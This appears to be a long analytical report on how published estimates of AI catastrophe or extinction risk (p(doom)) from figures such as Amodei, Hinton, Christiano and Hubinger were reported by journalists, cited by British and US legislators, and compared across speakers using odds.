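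The charge seems more plausible for executives who give no figure than for Amodei. His 25 percent is already above the median of 10 percent in the latest AI Impacts survey, and he moved from giving a range to giving its top figure, which is the opposite of softening. Altman and Hassabis could hold almost any credence without contradicting anything they have said. Amodei may still say more in private. He told Chang that he speaks to his staff for an hour every two weeks and that these talks are "totally uncensored". Coxon was there long enough to have heard roughly eight of them.

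## How journalists reported the ranges

Jacob Coxon complained that executives soften their words for the press. Journalists then change the words again, usually to shorten them. A reporter short of space can print only the upper end of a range, leave out the date, or describe the event more vividly than the speaker did. These changes may make the statement more or less alarming.

Four cases show how this happens, but they weren't randomly selected, so they don't show how often. Measuring that would require comparing a random selection of articles with the speakers' original words, which nobody seems to have done for p(doom) figures.

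### "One in four"

In October 2023 Dario Amodei told Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be 10 to 25 percent. Later that month *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), an article on the conservative American site NewsBusters, gave AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans" in its headline. The headline left out the lower limit and changed a catastrophe for civilisation into the end of the species. A collapse that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe for civilisation but would leave about seven billion alive.

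Anyone who read on could spot the change, because NewsBusters quoted the range in the third paragraph. It also quoted Amodei's next remark, that there was a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine. The second range is the first subtracted from 100, so the interview would also have supported a headline about a one in ten chance of catastrophe, or a nine in ten chance that all goes well. "Up to one in four" would have fitted too, and made clear that 25 percent was the upper limit.

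Other outlets kept the range. The description of Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), a podcast episode about science fiction and doomsday, gave both of Amodei's figures and quoted his description of the event. It added that even by his estimate, a more boring future was most likely. The title was much less careful, but it clearly wasn't a report of what Amodei had said.

Amodei later gave a single figure, 25 percent, so journalists had no lower limit to drop. But he described the event only as things going "really, really badly", which left writers to decide what that meant. The text of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* refers to AI "dooming us all", while the headline ties the 25 percent to job losses and security risks. The writer made a mistake, since these can't both be right. Job losses are the worse fit because Amodei seems to consider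 them much more likely than 25 percent.

### Whether Hinton went up

Geoffrey Hinton appeared on BBC Radio 4's Today programme in December 2024, when the former British chancellor Sajid Javid was guest editor. An interviewer asked whether Hinton had changed his view that there was a one in ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really," he said, "10 to 20 percent." Javid remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied, explaining that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

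The Guardian reported in its headline that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity over the next 30 years. The Irish Examiner ran a similar headline, *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*.

There is a case for saying that Hinton shortened the odds, at least at the upper end, when he moved from "10" to "10 to 20" percent. A 10 percent chance corresponds to betting odds of 9 to 1, and a 20 percent chance to 4 to 1. Javid put this to Hinton, who didn't deny it. Hinton also said that the technology was moving "much faster" than he had expected, which is a reason to raise an estimate.

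However, when the interviewer asked him directly whether he had changed his mind, he said not really. He had also given 10 to 20 percent at METR six months earlier, so if his estimate did rise from 10 percent, it had done so by June. And "if anything" normally introduces a small concession. Someone who says "I haven't changed my mind, and if anything I'm more worried" is reporting a slight increase in worry, which a headline about shortened odds presents as a distinct change.

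The headline's wording is defensible, but it misleads readers about what is new. "Hinton stands by" would have been more accurate, though a steady estimate makes a much weaker story than a rising one.

The comparison is also flawed because the two estimates describe different events. According to the Irish Examiner, Hinton had previously given a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome" and now gave 10 to 20 percent for human extinction. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophic outcome, so if both descriptions were exact, his worry would have grown by more than the headline suggests. More likely, neither was exact. In the article's report of the estimate, the only words quoted from Hinton are the two percentages. The references to extinction and three decades are in the reporter's words and may have come from the question he was asked.

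### Two headlines from one podcast

Journalists reported very different figures for Paul Christiano without changing any of his numbers. On a podcast in spring 2023, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover with many or most people dead, and a roughly even chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI. Al-Sibai's headline gave a 20 percent chance of an AI apocalypse, and The Independent's headline in May gave 50 percent.

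The interview supports both headlines. Al-Sibai's omits the lower limit of Christiano's range, as NewsBusters did with Amodei's, and the Independent's gives his answer to a broader question. But a reader who saw both would conclude that one outlet was wrong, or that Christiano had more than doubled his estimate within days.

In April, before the Independent's headline appeared, Christiano published a breakdown that put the chance that most people die at 20 percent. Most people who see "50 percent" and "doom" in a headline about AI will picture machines killing everyone, and on that reading the headline more than doubled his estimate. However, Christiano had used the word "doom" himself.

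### "Over 10 percent within the next decade"

The fullest record of how a figure changes comes from September 2026. Soon after Coxon posted his resignation on X, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger included colleagues in the belief that AI *could* do this, but gave the probability and the ten-year period as his own view. He also said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

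TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes a follow-up post in which he said that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* cites a BBC count of more than 10 million views for the first post.

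Journalists can report this estimate accurately in a sentence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* opens by saying that a lead researcher believes there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. That sentence includes the speaker, the lower bound, the event and the time frame. The BBC's opening sentence, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), gives the same details. A Wall Street Journal explainer, republished as Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, omits "personally" but still attributes the estimate of over 10 percent to Hubinger, so it loses nothing important.

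Three Anthropic researchers had posted that night, each giving a different time period. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", Samuel Marks wrote of "the next few years", and Hubinger gave a ten-year period ending in September 2036. Axios opened its report by saying that all three warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), a rewrite of the Axios report, used the phrase "before the decade is over", and The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* used "by 2030".

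This merging was imprecise but not unfair, because none of the three outlets attached a number to the shorter period, and Hubinger had begun his post by saying that Coxon was correct. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article went further, saying that "researchers" had estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", but nobody had given that estimate. The body of the article named the right man and gave the right period.

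The difference between the two periods is large, though they sound almost the same. If the risk were constant, a 10 percent chance over the ten years to September 2036 would mean only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030, and a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over the ten years. Hubinger may instead expect most of the risk to come early, but he didn't say so.

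The journalist Amanda Shendruk, a critic of these numbers, made the same slip in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). She quotes Hubinger's post word for word, then describes it as "a one in ten chance" and, a few lines later, as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

Several outlets changed "more than 10" percent to 10 percent in their headlines. Maxwell (2026) was titled *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and the Los Angeles Times asked whether there was really a 10 percent chance. Tom's Hardware kept "more than" in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, but joked in the line beneath it that this was "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". That comparison with an American football team's odds makes sense only if the figure is about 10 percent, because "more than 10" sets no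 upper limit.

These outlets reported Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" as 10 percent. He probably did mean something close to 10, since a person who believed 60 percent would be unlikely to say "more than 10". The outlets may therefore have come nearer to his actual credence than a strict reader who insists that it could be 90. But they were guessing, and they could easily have kept the words "more than".

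CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reversed the bound, reporting that Hubinger believed the chance was "under 10%" over the next decade. CNN supplies stories to other outlets, and the error also appears in the copies published under the same title by Scripps News and KSL, a Utah station. The Scripps copy says that Anthropic responded by pointing to Hubinger's follow-up post, while the KSL copy carries a full statement from a company spokesperson, so someone updated the article between the two versions without correcting the error.

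The most likely cause of the error is that someone misread the ">" sign. This put Hubinger's estimate below 10 percent, where his colleague Ben Mann's is. A reader could take "under 10%" to mean 1 percent.

Scribner also made the figure sound less alarming, though without misstating it. Scribner began the Axios article by saying that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase also describes the view of anyone who doesn't think such an outcome impossible, including most people who find the warnings absurd.

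According to the summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, Hubinger warned that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade. His use of "we" could suggest that he was speaking for Anthropic, but he gave the timeframe in a sentence that began "I personally". The distinction matters to Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares. The company's own statement mentioned "unprecedented risks" but gave no probability.

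The Indian newspaper Financial Express was the most careful on this point. It said outright that Hubinger's figure was a personal assessment and not an official Anthropic forecast. Yet it also printed, in quotation marks, a sentence about a greater than 10 percent chance that he never wrote, apparently assembled from two of his. By contrast, the headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* asked why companies do nothing "despite knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. One researcher's credence had become an industry's knowledge, and the number had disappeared. (The text beneath it says that he "personally believes" the chance is more than 10 percent.)

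Maxwell's summary added a condition, giving a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contains no such condition, and if he had meant one, his overall estimate could be well below 10 percent.

Most of these changes are in headlines, summaries and opening lines. Axios, the Los Angeles Times, The Daily Beast and Eastern Eye all gave "next decade" and "more than 10 percent" correctly further down, where only people who read that far will see them. The Daily Beast also asks readers to register or subscribe.

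### One column for everything

Lists of p(doom) values leave out the sentences in which the numbers were stated. Shendruk's short list, headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)", gives Sam Altman more than 0 percent, Amodei 10 to 25, Elon Musk 10 to 30, Dan Hendrycks more than 80 and Eliezer Yudkowsky more than 95. Wikipedia's table and PauseAI's page also put point estimates, bounds and ranges in a single column.

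The column presents different kinds of entries as if they were comparable. Altman's entry rules out only a zero probability of catastrophe, so it hardly belongs in a list of estimates. Yudkowsky's entry is narrower than it looks, because it covers only 95 to 100 percent.

Anyone sorting such a list or drawing it as a bar chart has to turn every entry into one number, and the order depends on how they do it. The table shows how the order changes for five speakers, using Shendruk's range for Musk and treating "over 10" as 10 to 100.

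| Speaker | Figure | Bar at the lower limit | Bar at the midpoint | Bar at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 10 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | 10 | 55 | 100 |

Bengio appears the most worried of the five in a bar chart of the lower limits, but ties with Hinton as the least worried in a chart of the upper limits. Hubinger moves from a tie for least worried to most worried by a wide margin. A chart could avoid this by drawing each range as a line between its limits, with an arrowhead where there is no upper limit. But readers would still be comparing Hubinger's range, which covers ten years, with ranges that have no date.

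Lists also give different figures for the same person. Musk's estimate is 10 to 30 percent on Shendruk's list and "around 20%" in Scribner's article, published a week earlier. Most lists give no dates, so old figures keep appearing. Scribner gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent, his range from 2023, although in September 2025 Amodei had told the head of Axios, where Scribner works, that it was 25 percent.

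Scribner gives readers more context than most lists do. He notes that what counts as "doom" varies from person to person, and he includes Hinton's "wild guess" remark.

His article also contains a bar chart, based on research by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, of experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophic harm from different AI risks between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The estimates range from 12.8 percent for false information to 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities. They don't show that the experts are more worried than Hinton, whose 10 to 20 percent is among the p(doom) figures below the chart, because catastrophic harm is a much less severe outcome than the end of humanity, even though the chart covers only about five years.

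Shendruk's chart raises a different problem, because the choice of axis can make a speaker look precise or vague. The chart uses data from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute exercise in which 169 experts and forecasters estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. In nearly every group the answers ran from 0 to about 75 percent, and the highest median was 4.75 percent, among general experts on existential risk. The chart gives extra space to values from 1 to 10 percent, where that median falls, which makes sense for comparing groups. But on a scale like that, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a range from 1 to 10 percent looks as long as one from 10 to 100, although the second covers ten times as many percentage points.

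### Whether to print the numbers

In December 2023 Kevin Roose introduced many New York Times readers to p(doom) as a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk objects to calling it a statistic, because statistics come from data and nobody has measured anything here. She calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasts of rain and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on long records, but there are no such records for extinction by AI. The figure relies on the speaker's reputation instead, and she thinks the percent sign makes people forget this.

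She is right about the effect of the percent sign, and the coverage of Hubinger supports her. "More than 10 percent" sounds like a finding, particularly when journalists leave out "he believes". She also quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who go further and say that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches "more credible than yours or ours". She cites an AI Impacts paper in which the researchers concede that experts often forecast badly.

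But if experts know nothing special about AI extinction, a confident expert who puts the risk near zero deserves no more trust than Hubinger does. Such ignorance would be a reason to distrust Hubinger's number, but it wouldn't support assuming that the true risk is small.

Her comparison with religious prophets, who have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, is weaker. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so the record could only contain failures.

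Shendruk also complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of such harm, lists more than 1,600 incidents, though she concedes that the data are very imprecise. Her examples include a self-driving car that struck a child in California and scammers who used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. She doesn't show that readers who worry about extinction care less about fraud. They might care more, if one AI story leads them to read others. But front-page space is limited, and one post on X took up a lot of it for a week in September 2026.

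Axios made the opposite case in a note from Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who wrote the report on the three researchers. They admitted that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise", which is close to what Shendruk says. They published the warnings anyway because the people who build AI see models that the public doesn't, and because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly worried over several months. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was more suspicious. According to IBTimes Australia, she told the BBC she was shocked but said some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market listings.

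VandeHei and Allen have the better argument for reporting the figure as a fact about the person. It is news that the head of alignment science at a leading AI company thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance of everyone dying, even if he is wrong, as it would be if an airline's chief engineer were afraid to fly. But Shendruk is more persuasive in arguing against reporting it as a fact about AI. Journalists can respect both arguments by naming the speaker in the same sentence as the number, as CBS News did.

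The 10 percent figure may not have been the most important part of Hubinger's post. Eastern Eye's article presented Anthropic's lack of a sufficient plan to prevent the outcome he described as more alarming. Hubinger is in an excellent position to know whether his own company has a plan, whereas nobody is in a good position to know the chance of extinction. Most headlines led with the 10 percent or the killing of all humans, and few mentioned the plan.

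In their Axios note, VandeHei and Allen also wrote that members of Congress and officials in the relevant federal agencies especially needed to know what the makers of AI feared.

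## How legislators and officials used the figures

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio testified before the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. That month, Amodei had publicly put the probability of catastrophe at "maybe 10% or 20%" and Bengio had put it at around 20 percent. Neither figure came up at the hearing. In *Transcript*, the full exchange that Hendrix (2023) published four days later, no senator asks for a probability of catastrophe and no witness offers one.

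The numbers the witnesses gave the senators were timelines. Amodei said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, had read the written testimony and put the timeline at two years. Bengio said human-level AI could be "within a few years or decades". Blumenthal later told the witnesses that they all agreed superhuman AI was not decades away. Bengio replied that he completely agreed about the timeline, but then said it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Blumenthal had reduced both ranges to their more alarming end, much as headline writers did with Amodei's "10 to 25 percent" that October.

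Bengio came closest to giving a probability when he said that the right regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of a hundred". That would reduce a 20 percent chance to 0.2 percent. This figure is arguably more useful to a legislator than a p(doom) because it estimates what a law would achieve, but Bengio called it the result of "my calculations" and didn't show them.

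Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, was more interested in who would own the technology. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by his office, summarizes his questions about Big Tech's stake in smaller AI companies, supply chains and jobs moved abroad.

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, had debated advanced AI the day before. According to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), one peer quoted a "50:50 chance" that AI would reach certain abilities by 2025, such as understanding that it is a machine. The peer gave no odds for AI disempowering humanity, but said Hinton and Bengio thought such things might become possible within five to 20 years.

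### Five quotations

Legislators began quoting p(doom) figures in the debates of late 2025 and early 2026. The table shows five who did.

| Speaker | Date | Figure, and whose | Event as quoted | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iqbal Mohamed, MP | December 2025 | "More than 50%", Hinton | "The existential threat" | For an AI bill |
| Lord Fairfax of Cameron | 8 January 2026 | 10 to 25 percent, Amodei | AI "destroying humanity" | For a ban on developing superintelligence |
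| Lord Strasburger | 29 January 2026 | 5 to 20 percent, experts in general | "Existential catastrophe" | For a moratorium and binding international rules |
| Lord Markham | 29 January 2026 | "10% or so", "serious and knowledgeable people" | Not stated | Against a one-sided moratorium |
| Bernie Sanders, US senator | March 2026 | 10 to 20 percent, Hinton | AI wiping "us" out | For a moratorium on new AI data centres |

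Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The text of his speech in Westminster Brief's *AI Safety* shows that he quoted Hinton's "more than 50%" from METR in June 2024 and left out the lower range Hinton gave in the same answer. An MP who wanted the strongest accurate quotation would pick the higher figure, but Mohamed did not tell his audience that Hinton's public estimate was 10 to 20 percent.

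Fairfax, a Conservative, told a Lords committee that the head of Anthropic had "assessed the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Amodei had given that range for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which need not destroy humanity. The range was also more than two years old, and in September 2025 he had said 25 percent.

Campaigners helped to prepare some of these speeches. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI and urged MPs to read the group's briefing. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, as did Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the 29 January debate in which Strasburger and Markham spoke. This help may explain why speakers kept using the same quotations, with several also repeating the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and why they cited the figures without their original qualifications.

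None of the five cited only the upper limit or used a phrase such as "as high as 25 percent". Fairfax, Strasburger and Sanders gave the full range, which many headlines did not.

Ministers did not cite probability figures in their answers. In the January debates Lord Leong and Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, described the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, and its work on more than 30 of them. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, took questions in the Commons that September, after Evan Hubinger had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him about Anthropic withholding its latest model from the institute. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", a phrase that could cover anything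 from a hacked power station to human extinction.

Lina Khan put her p(doom) at about 15 percent while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. This was her personal estimate, not a finding by the commission. It's hard to see how the commission could have used it, because its cases against companies depend on what those companies did to consumers or competitors.

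### When the lower limit is enough

Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, made the fullest argument based on a probability range. According to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2026), he said that reviews of expert opinion suggested a 5 to 20 percent probability of existential catastrophe, which he called "not even near zero". He added that "even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry" and concluded that a moratorium and binding international regulation were "our only hope".

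His argument doesn't depend on the 20 percent figure, or really on the 5 percent one, since he thinks 1 percent would be enough. It therefore holds even though some experts give figures below 5 percent. About a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey said 1 percent or less. He also cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance. In the next year's round the median was 5 percent, so a majority gave less than 10 percent, but his argument doesn't depend on the 10 percent figure either.

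At the 2023 Senate hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AI with the nuclear industry, and the comparison holds up well. He recalled that designers originally had to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later became once in a million years, and it is now once in 10 million. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade, at a constant rate, is about 1 percent a year, or roughly one catastrophe a century. That is about a hundred times the rate allowed by the original standard and a hundred thousand times the rate allowed today. Even a 1 percent chance per decade would be ten times the original limit, and extinction would be a much greater disaster than a core accident.

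Markham, a Conservative, accepted that a risk of "10% or so" was "pretty significant" and didn't question where the figure came from. But he thought that refusing to build superintelligence might let someone worse build it. Regulators don't face that problem when they refuse to license a reactor, because the country will get its electricity some other way. He opposed a moratorium that bound only one side because nuclear weapons, which are much harder to build and hide than superintelligence, had still reached North Korea. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West doing so.

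His argument is one where the width of the range could change the answer. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if Western companies build superintelligence first and 30 percent if a hostile state does. Under a one-sided moratorium, let q be the chance that the hostile state builds it, and assume that otherwise nobody does. The risk with the moratorium is then

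30 × q percent

and the moratorium lowers the risk only if this is less than 10, so q has to be below one third. If the Western figure is 20 percent, q only has to be below two thirds. Someone who thinks a hostile state has an even chance of succeeding gets a risk of 15 percent with the moratorium, which is worse than 10 and better than 20. She should vote against the moratorium at one end of Hinton's range and for it at the other.

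This works only if the doubt is about how well Western companies would handle the technology. If the doubt is about the technology itself, both figures should move together. If the hostile state stays three times as dangerous, 20 percent for the West goes with 60 percent for the other side, and the moratorium helps only when q is below one third, whatever the Western figure is. The width of the range again makes no difference to whether the moratorium helps. A legislator therefore needs to know what the experts are unsure about, as well as their estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

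Much of the disagreement was about whether other countries would join a moratorium. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium rather than a unilateral one, and pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative who agreed that the danger was real, doubted that one was possible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, called a moratorium unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. None of these positions depended on the risk being described as "5 to 20 percent" rather than "a serious risk".

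### When the spread means that nobody knows

In the British debates, the argument from disagreement was about when superintelligence would arrive and whether it would arrive at all. Opponents of regulation could also argue that a range of 5 to 20 percent, or 10 to 25 percent, proves that the experts are guessing and that governments should wait, but Markham did not.

Lloyd told the Lords on 26 January that superintelligence was the subject of "ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Eight days later Leong likewise referred to "considerable debate", and added that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* reproduces an exchange in which a peer who favoured the government's light approach said that most experts expected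 general AI "between 2040 and 2045, if at all", then asked what ministers were doing to help small AI firms win government contracts.

The peer cited a range of dates as a reason to focus on something nearer. The argument has some force, since a government with limited time may sensibly deal with problems it is sure about. But a five-year range is rather precise for a question on which the minister had just reported 2030 as a serious possibility, and it is odd to pair that range with "if at all".

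The argument has a gap when applied to probabilities, because uncertainty in itself doesn't lower a probability. If a legislator trusts the experts enough to accept that the risk is between 5 and 20 percent, every figure she is considering is at least 5 percent. If she doesn't trust them at all, she has no range, and no evidence that the risk is near zero.

Uncertainty can justify finding out more before doing something expensive. Leong made a similar argument on 8 January, warning that without a shared scientific understanding the government risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". His government was funding research, including up to £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI controllable. Whether the need for more research is a good reason to postpone a law depends on how soon the evidence will arrive compared with the danger. Fairfax thought there might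 be a window of five years, and Baroness Cass feared it was shorter. A minister who expects general AI in the 2040s has time to wait for better evidence, while one who thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2030 has much less, even if both put the eventual risk at 10 percent.

The reactor designers in Russell's comparison had to show that an accident was unlikely, and would have lost their licence if they had answered "nobody knows". Russell said the figures for reactors came from real scientific understanding of materials and designs, and that the equivalent understanding of AI systems was in its infancy. At the same hearing, Amodei compared AI to aircraft a few years after the invention of flying, when nobody could tell which machines would crash, and he wanted mandatory testing for that reason. Both men treated ignorance about the risk as a reason to regulate. The opposite conclusion requires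 assuming that companies may release a system until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

### What got into the legal texts

On 25 March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez launched a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*). A draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), dated the evening before, includes among its opening findings that Hinton believes there is a "10 to 20 percent chance [for artificial intelligence] to wipe us out". Hinton had given the same range for AI taking control in his 2025 CBS interview, so Congress would be recording one of several versions of his estimate.

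The finding records only that Hinton "stated that he believes" the figure, so it is accurate whatever the real risk is. The neighbouring findings cover Jeff Bezos's plans to automate warehouse jobs and the size of a data centre that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana. The draft quotes Amodei on the loss of entry-level jobs, his doubts about humanity's maturity and his support for trying to slow AI down if other countries do too, but it leaves out his 10 to 25 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

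The findings in Sanders's draft explain why Congress is acting, and the sections after them set out what people must do. Those later sections contain no probabilities, and their requirements don't depend on Hinton's estimate. They define an AI data centre partly by a 20-megawatt electricity threshold and bar anyone from building or upgrading one until Congress passes further laws. Those laws would have to provide for federal review of AI products to ensure, among other things, that they don't threaten "the future of humanity". They would also have to protect workers from displacement and households from higher electricity bills, and ensure that new data centres create union jobs.

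The moratorium also fits Hinton's risk only loosely, because companies could go on training models in the data centres they already have. In the announcement from Senator Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez mentioned the "existential harm AI poses to our society" straight after describing surveillance by immigration agents, sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electricity bills, so she presumably meant something much wider than extinction.

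California legislators have used thresholds of harm. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. SB 1047, the stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024, focused on "critical harm", which included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

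These definitions are almost the reverse of a p(doom). Hinton gives a number for the probability and describes the event in words that change from one interview to the next, while SB 53 gives a number for the size of the event and describes the probability as "foreseeable and material". Lawyers have reason to prefer SB 53's approach, because after an incident a court can count the injured and add up the damage, but it cannot check whether the chance beforehand was 10 percent or 20. Regulators can work with probabilities when engineers have a method for calculating them, as they do in the nuclear standards, but nobody has such a method for AI catastrophe.

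The legal threshold is also far below extinction, so Hinton's range gives little indication of how likely it is to be met. The event that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62 percent chance of happening by the end of 2050 is closer to the legal definition, although SB 53 also counts injuries and sets a much lower sum for damage.

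## Whether a wider range meant a less firmly held view

A legislator who hears "10 to 20 percent" from one expert and "10 to 90 percent" from another will probably assume that the second holds his view less firmly and would change it more in response to new evidence or a good argument. If that assumption is right, people who gave wide ranges should have changed their figures more in later years than people who gave narrow ranges or single numbers. They should also have sounded less sure and conceded more in debate. Checking the first prediction requires a measure that works for both the width of a range and the size of a change.

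### Width in odds

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper is a poor way to compare how wide ranges are. The ranges 1 to 11 percent and 45 to 55 percent both span 10 points, but the first covers an elevenfold difference in risk. Dividing the upper limit by the lower gives a result that depends on whether the range is stated as the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. A 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe gives a ratio of 2, while the equivalent 80 to 90 percent chance of avoiding it gives about 1.1.

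Odds don't have either fault. If p is the probability of an event, its odds are

p / (1 − p)

and the width of a range is the odds at the upper limit divided by the odds at the lower one. Odds at 10 percent are 1/9 and at 20 percent 1/4, so "10 to 20 percent" has a width of 2.25, and "80 to 90 percent" has the same. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent has a width of 3, Legg's 5 to 50 has 19, and Leike's 10 to 90 has 81. A single figure has a width of 1.

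The ratio between the odds at the two ends of a range also measures how strong evidence must be to move someone from one end to the other. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds of catastrophe by the number of times likelier that evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 10 to 20 percent would take evidence 2.25 times likelier if catastrophe is coming, and moving from 10 to 90 percent would take evidence 81 times likelier.

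Measuring a range's width by odds gives strange results close to 0 and 100 percent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.9 to 99.999999 percent, a range that spans less than a tenth of a percentage point but has a width of about 100,000 in odds. If a wider range meant a less firmly held view, as the legislator assumed, he would hold his view far less firmly than Leike, although even his lower limit is near certainty. The measure is more useful for ranges like Hinton's and Leike's, which are well away from 0 and 100 percent.

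### Who changed their figure

The table applies the measure to later changes in the speakers' estimates. Where a speaker gave a range, the table uses its midpoint to calculate the change. It leaves out Scott Aaronson because his earlier 2 percent comes from a list that somebody else read out.

| Speaker | Earlier figure | Width | Later figure | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, June 2024 | 2.25 | 10–20%, October 2026 | None |
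| Elon Musk | 10–20%, March 2024 | 2.25 | 20%, February 2025 | 1.4 times |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25%, October 2023 | 3 | 25%, September 2025 | 1.6 times |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70%, 2023 | 1 | 70–80%, April 2025 | 1.3 times |
| Liam Robins | 3.38%, 2025 | 1 | 17.42%, August 2026 | 6 times |
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20%, around 2021 | 1 | Over 80%, 2023 | At least 16 times |
| Shane Legg | 5–50%, 2011 | 19 | None known | Unknown |
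| Jan Leike | 10–90%, 2023 | 81 | None known | Unknown |

The two largest changes came from people who gave a single figure. If Anyone Builds It quotes Hendrycks as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80 percent, up from about 20 two years earlier, which raises the odds from 1/4 to at least 4. The earlier figure was approximate and given from memory, but even if it had been 25 percent, the odds would have risen at least twelvefold. Amodei's estimate, by contrast, moved only to one end of the range he had already given.

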